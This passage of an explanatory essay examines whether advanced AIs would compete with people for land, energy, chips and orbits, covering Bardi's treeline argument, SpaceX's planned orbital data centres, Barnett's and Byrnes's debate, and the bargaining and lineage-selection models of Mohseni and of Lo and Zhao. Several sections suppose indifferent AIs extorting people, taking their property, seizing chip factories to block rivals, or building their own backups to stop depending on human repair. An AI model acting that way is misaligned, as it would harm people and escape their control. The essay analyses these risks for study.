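Some writers on online forums go further and argue that a far more capable AI would use resources we have no use for. People get energy from uranium, which ants can't use, and a superintelligent AI might get its energy from something we have never thought of using. Others expect AIs to leave for space. Earth has about 0.0003% of the solar system's mass and receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI with access to the rest could leave us the whole planet and give up very little matter or energy.

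### Why the niches may still overlap

People have usually kept using old resources after they started using new ones. Societies with nuclear power still farm, log and mine, and even sharing a joke online takes copper and electricity. The comparison with ants also leaves out competition for land. Builders flatten anthills to make room for roads, even though they don't want the ants' food.

Space has plenty of room, but AIs would start on Earth. All their chips, factories and power stations are here, so they would have to build the first rockets and mining machines with Earth's metal and energy. They could also keep using Earth's resources after expanding into space. In the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model, an agent usually does best by using resources from both.

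Continued growth would eventually fill the empty places. If data centres ran entirely on solar power and their electricity use kept growing by 17% a year, as it did in 2025, they would need the whole Sahara in about 45 years. At 50% a year, the rate at AI-focused sites, it would take about 17 years. In space, a population that started out using as much sunlight as reaches Earth and doubled every year would need the Sun's entire output after 31 years. Growth rates like these probably won't last that long, but the argument that there is room for everyone depends on growth slowing at some point.

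Collecting most of the Sun's light would also leave Earth dark and frozen, unless the AIs left a gap in their collectors to let sunlight reach us. They would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of their energy by doing so. An AI that cared about people even slightly might gladly accept that loss, but one that didn't care at all would need some other reason to leave the gap.

### Bardi's treeline

In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with Anthropic's model Claude, the chemist Ugo Bardi argues for both competition and separation. He starts from competitive exclusion, in which the more efficient user of a resource pushes out the other. This doesn't require AIs to want anything or to fight anyone. People use land mostly to grow food, while AIs would use it for solar panels. In the extreme case, panels would cover the Earth and nothing living could survive.

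But competition for the same resource doesn't always end this way. Trees usually outcompete grass for light, but grass survives high on mountains where trees can't grow. Bardi expects a similar boundary between AIs and people. Solar panels do poorly in cloudy tropical forests, in monsoon regions and at latitudes above about 60 degrees. He estimates that 30% to 40% of the world's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. AIs would also have a strong reason to expand into space, where a panel receives about seven times as much sunlight as the best sites on Earth receive on average.

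Trees die above the treeline, but solar panels in cloudy places only produce less power, which weakens the comparison. Germany is much cloudier than the Sahara and still has more than 100 gigawatts of solar panels. The boundary between AIs and people would therefore depend on prices, and would move towards us as AIs ran out of better sites. Bardi accepts that AIs could put panels on the poorer land too, so his case for separation depends mainly on outer space being more attractive.

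Bardi points out that AIs in space would still have to get silicon, aluminium, copper and many other materials from solid bodies. The Moon, Mars and the asteroids might supply most of them, which would avoid the large amount of energy needed to lift material out of Earth's gravity. Even so, he expects AIs to mine whatever people have left in the ground here. People would then lose the competition for copper, though peacefully. They would keep the temperate and polar regions but would have to recycle metal from the ruins of our civilisation, and might return to farming with a smaller population.

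### A million satellites

Companies are already planning to move some computing into orbit. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's request to launch up to a million orbital data centres, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, describes satellites 70 to 75 metres in size that would orbit at heights of 500 to 1,002 kilometres. The plan is partly meant to avoid the physical and regulatory limits on data centres on the ground. The first should be in orbit by 2033, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

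The plan gives some support to the argument for space, because at least one company thinks that constant sunlight and fewer local restrictions could be worth the cost of launching computers and the large radiators they need. But the satellites would stay close to Earth, with the lowest about as far above the ground as Edinburgh is from London, and their parts would come from factories on Earth.

Suppose each satellite ran 100 kilowatts of computers. A million of them would use 100 gigawatts, nearly twice the average power of all the world's data centres in 2025. At one chip per kilowatt, they would need 100 million AI chips, at least five times as many as manufacturers are selling in 2026. If the satellites lasted five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year, and nobody could recycle the metal that burned up as old ones fell. On these assumptions, moving computers to orbit would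 reduce competition for land and grid power, but it could worsen the competition for chips and memory, in which buyers of cheap phones are already losing out.

Satellites also compete for things that data centres on the ground hardly use. Two satellites can't safely occupy the same place, and radio signals on the same frequency can interfere with each other. The Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society have expressed concern about collisions, damage to the atmosphere from falling satellites, and effects on astronomy. The FCC attached conditions to its approval, including spectrum restrictions and safeguards against interference, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

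As with the memory shortage, the demand comes from a company, so we can't infer from the plan where AIs would choose to put their computers.

### Would an AI that doesn't need people harm them?

AIs could also harm people to stop us from getting in their way, even if they had no use for our land. Matthew Barnett's post *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) proposes giving AIs some legal rights, such as the right to own property, so that they can pursue their goals without deception or violence. In the discussion below the post, Barnett argues that as AIs come to dominate the economy, they will find it easier to harm people but will have less reason to do so. He compares people's future position to that of hunter-gatherers today. Almost nobody has a reason to fight hunter-gatherers, but many people might if they controlled the world's major governments.

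The history of hunter-gatherers makes this less reassuring. They once lived across most of the habitable world, but farmers and herders took over nearly all of it. Hunter-gatherers are no longer in anyone's way partly because they have already lost most of their land.

Barnett considers a similar objection about wild animals, which people often kill by clearing forests, without wishing to harm them. He gives three reasons AIs might treat us better than we treat those animals. People can negotiate, trade and keep agreements. AIs might adopt norms that protect less capable agents, since any of them could one day be less capable than its successors. And people could enhance their own abilities, perhaps by moving their minds into computers.

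In the same discussion, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes the second reason. Most people care a lot about how they look to those they respect, so they follow norms and help to punish anyone who doesn't. If AIs lacked that motive, they would follow norms only if somebody enforced them, and the enforcers might join the rule-breakers. Byrnes thinks AIs with no concern for people could agree to take everything we own, or extort us by threatening to. Barnett answers that even then, people would probably be no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth.

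The third reason has a different problem. People who moved their minds onto computers would no longer need farmland, but they would need the same chips and electricity as the AIs.

People might also remain a threat because they could build another powerful AI. They couldn't do that without advanced chips, so an AI worried about new rivals might only need to control the chip factories. That would be far less drastic than killing everyone, but it would still take something valuable from us.

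### What people could get by bargaining

Barnett's first reason, that people can trade, works only if they have something to offer. Mohseni presents a model of how much people could get from an AI that didn't care about them. It divides one unit of resources between the two sides. If people receive a share x, their welfare is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything, so x was 1, and s was also 1. AI raises s. People are as well off as before if sx = 1, so they need a share of x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources five times as productive, s is 5 and x_h is 0.2. People would need only a fifth of what they used to have.

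The AI also has a reason to give people some of the resources, because it may depend on their work. It is fully productive only if people receive at least x̄, the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they receive less, its productivity falls to a fraction θ of its full level, where θ measures how independent the AI is of people.

Suppose the AI could produce 100 units if it had all the resources and still had people's help. If it keeps everything and loses their help, it produces 100θ. If it gives people a large enough share x to keep them working, it produces 100(1 − x). An AI with no concern for people therefore gains from the exchange only if x is less than 1 − θ. People gain only if x is more than x_h, and x also has to be at least x̄. A share that leaves both better off exists only if

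θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

where max means the larger of the two. If x̄ is 0.1 and x_h is 0.2, the limit is 0.8.

| Independence (θ) | What the AI produces alone | Largest share it could give without losing | People's welfare at that share, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50% | 145% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30% | 123% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 85 | 15% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 95 | None | 0% |

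In the last row, the AI would be worse off if it gave up more than 5% in return for people's help. That isn't enough to keep them working, so the AI gives them nothing.

The condition doesn't depend directly on how capable the AI is. If it became ten times as capable, it would produce ten times as much both with and without people's help, so the comparison wouldn't change. Capability matters indirectly, because more capable AIs would probably need people less.

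Economic growth helps people less than one might expect. If AI made resources 100 times as productive in human hands, people would need only 1% of them to be as well off as before. But the limit on θ would rise only from 0.8 to 0.9, because keeping people at work would still take 10%. An AI more independent than that wouldn't give people even 1%, however small the loss.

People can also end up worse off when a deal that would benefit both sides is possible. An AI with a very strong bargaining position could offer only the 10% that keeps people working, leaving them with 62% of their earlier welfare. They would accept if they expected to do even worse without a deal. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A share that benefited both sides existed in 62.3% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 36.8%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

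Some people would keep their bargaining power longer than others. If several similar groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5% of the population who control what the AI depends on stay better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. The other 95% already need the AI to care about them when θ is 0.5, because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict.

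For a while, people could get resources from AIs by threatening them instead of trading with them. A fully independent AI would only give people the fifth of its potential output that they need if they could otherwise destroy more than that. If people could destroy 30 units, the threat would work against an AI that could produce 100 units, but not against one that could produce 1,000.

Without trade or threats, people's welfare depends on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni gives the AI a goal that combines its own output with human welfare. In the example above, human welfare must have a weight of at least 76% if the AI could produce 10 units, and 99.7% if it could produce 1,000. The exact percentages depend on how one measures output and welfare, and the rise towards 100% also depends on the earlier premise of insatiable goals.

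In a concession to the argument for separate niches, Mohseni says that if an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, people are no worse off than before when bargaining fails. This holds even if the AI neither needs them nor cares about them. Mohseni adds that people can lose a great deal without a war, since an AI could outbid them for land, energy and materials.

We can't use the model to judge which of these is more likely, because it assumes a single stock of resources that is useful to both sides. People who expect separate niches reject that assumption. For example, giving an AI a square kilometre of the Moon would not take anything away from farmers.

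### How human help could favour helpful AIs

In Mohseni's bargaining results, AIs are a single party that pursues a goal. Lo and Zhao instead model many competing lineages and ask which would spread, whether or not any of them wants to. In their model, some copies in a lineage use part of their resources to provide a service for people, and the others use everything to multiply. Helping is a disadvantage in normal times but can be an advantage when something goes wrong.

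Copies in a lineage may share the same weights, data or hardware, so one fault can stop them all. If people mainly restore the copies that helped them, a lineage with some helpful copies is more likely to recover. Suppose each cycle of training and release has a 2% chance of such a failure, helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, and people restore every helpful copy after a failure but none of the others.

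After 100 cycles with two failures, a lineage in which a fifth of the copies help is about 170 times as large as one in which all of them do, because it gives up much less growth to protect against failures. A lineage with no helpful copies grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out.

Now suppose that AIs can also restore themselves, a quarter as well as people can restore them. The lineage that never helps survives both failures and ends up more than twice as large as the one in which a fifth of the copies help. If people judge AIs perfectly and offer no rewards apart from restoration, the most successful proportion of helpful copies is

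p/c − (1 − p) × h_A/h_H

or zero if this is negative. Here p is the chance of a failure, c is the cost of helping, and h_A and h_H are how many copies AIs and people can restore for each one that failed. With a p of 0.02 and a c of 0.10, the proportion falls from 20% to zero once AIs can restore about a fifth as many copies as people can. People's help would still be useful to them, but no longer worth what it cost to earn.

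People's mistakes also weaken the effect, because some of the help then goes to unhelpful copies. With the same numbers, people would have to judge at least 86% of copies correctly for any helpfulness to survive, even if AIs couldn't restore themselves.

AIs could become less dependent on people without getting any better at repairs. Suppose they can restore only 2% as many copies as people can. If the AI population grows elevenfold while total human repair work stays the same, each copy gets only an eleventh as much human help. AIs can then restore 22% as many copies as people can, and natural selection stops favouring helpful copies. Lineages might also invest in their own backups. Lo and Zhao find that lineages would switch abruptly from helping people to investing in backups once backups restored more copies for the same loss of growth.

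People might also stop checking which AIs are helpful, because checking takes effort while the benefits of better AIs may go to everyone. In Lo and Zhao's model, checking is an inherited human trait, and people who check gradually die out if they get no special benefit from it. This part of the model is hard to apply to real societies, where a government could use taxes to pay inspectors.

Even if some helpfulness survives, it may not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, changing only the timing of failures. In 52% of them, AIs became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In one example, several early failures slowed the AIs down and gave people time to increase their repair capacity. With fewer early failures, AIs multiplied before people could increase that capacity, and the human population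 declined towards zero.

Total dependence on humans for repair would protect people in a different way. If the human population shrank, it would repair fewer AIs, and each failure would do more damage to the AI population. With fewer AIs to harm them, people could then recover. Under the model's assumptions, these AIs could do a lot of damage but could not drive humanity to extinction.

### Comparing the two models

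| | Mohseni | Lo and Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| Who competes | People and AIs, mostly as two parties | Many AI lineages, which people can help or ignore |
| What drives AI behaviour | A goal | Growth over many generations |
| What people can offer | Work, institutions and infrastructure | Repairs after a failure, and sometimes other resources |
| Limit in the examples | AIs keep 80% of their productivity without people | AIs can restore about 20% as many copies as people can |
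| Source of harm to people | Losing resources if bargaining fails | Unhelpful AIs reduce human population growth |

The 80% and 20% limits measure different kinds of independence. An AI lineage with good automatic backups could pass Lo and Zhao's limit while still needing people to make its chips. Natural selection would no longer favour helping people in return for repairs, but an AI that planned ahead would still have a reason to pay them for chips. The reverse could happen if AIs automated most production but still needed people to recover from rare disasters.

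Mohseni's model probably fits a few powerful AIs that can plan and negotiate, while Lo and Zhao's fits a large population in which success depends on what people choose to keep running. Both leave out much of how institutions work. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) includes governance in a model where people and AIs each supply things the other needs. In this model, coexistence can be stable, but too little or too much governance can lead to domination or hold back development. However, the model assumes this mutual dependence from the start, whereas Mohseni, like Lo and Zhao, asks whether it would last.

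Neither Mohseni nor Lo and Zhao calculate how far the two niches would overlap. Mohseni represents the harm with a number for how much people lose when there is no deal, and Lo and Zhao use a number for how strongly unhelpful AI activity slows human population growth. If the first number were zero and the second small enough, people would do no worse than before, even alongside completely independent and indifferent AIs.

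To estimate those numbers, someone would have to replace the single stock of resources with several, such as farmland, desert, orbits, copper and memory chips, and work out how much of each resource AIs would use as they multiplied. The overlap with human use could be close to zero for desert and very large for memory chips, so a growing AI population might not take any of a farmer's land but still make phones too expensive for the farmer to buy.
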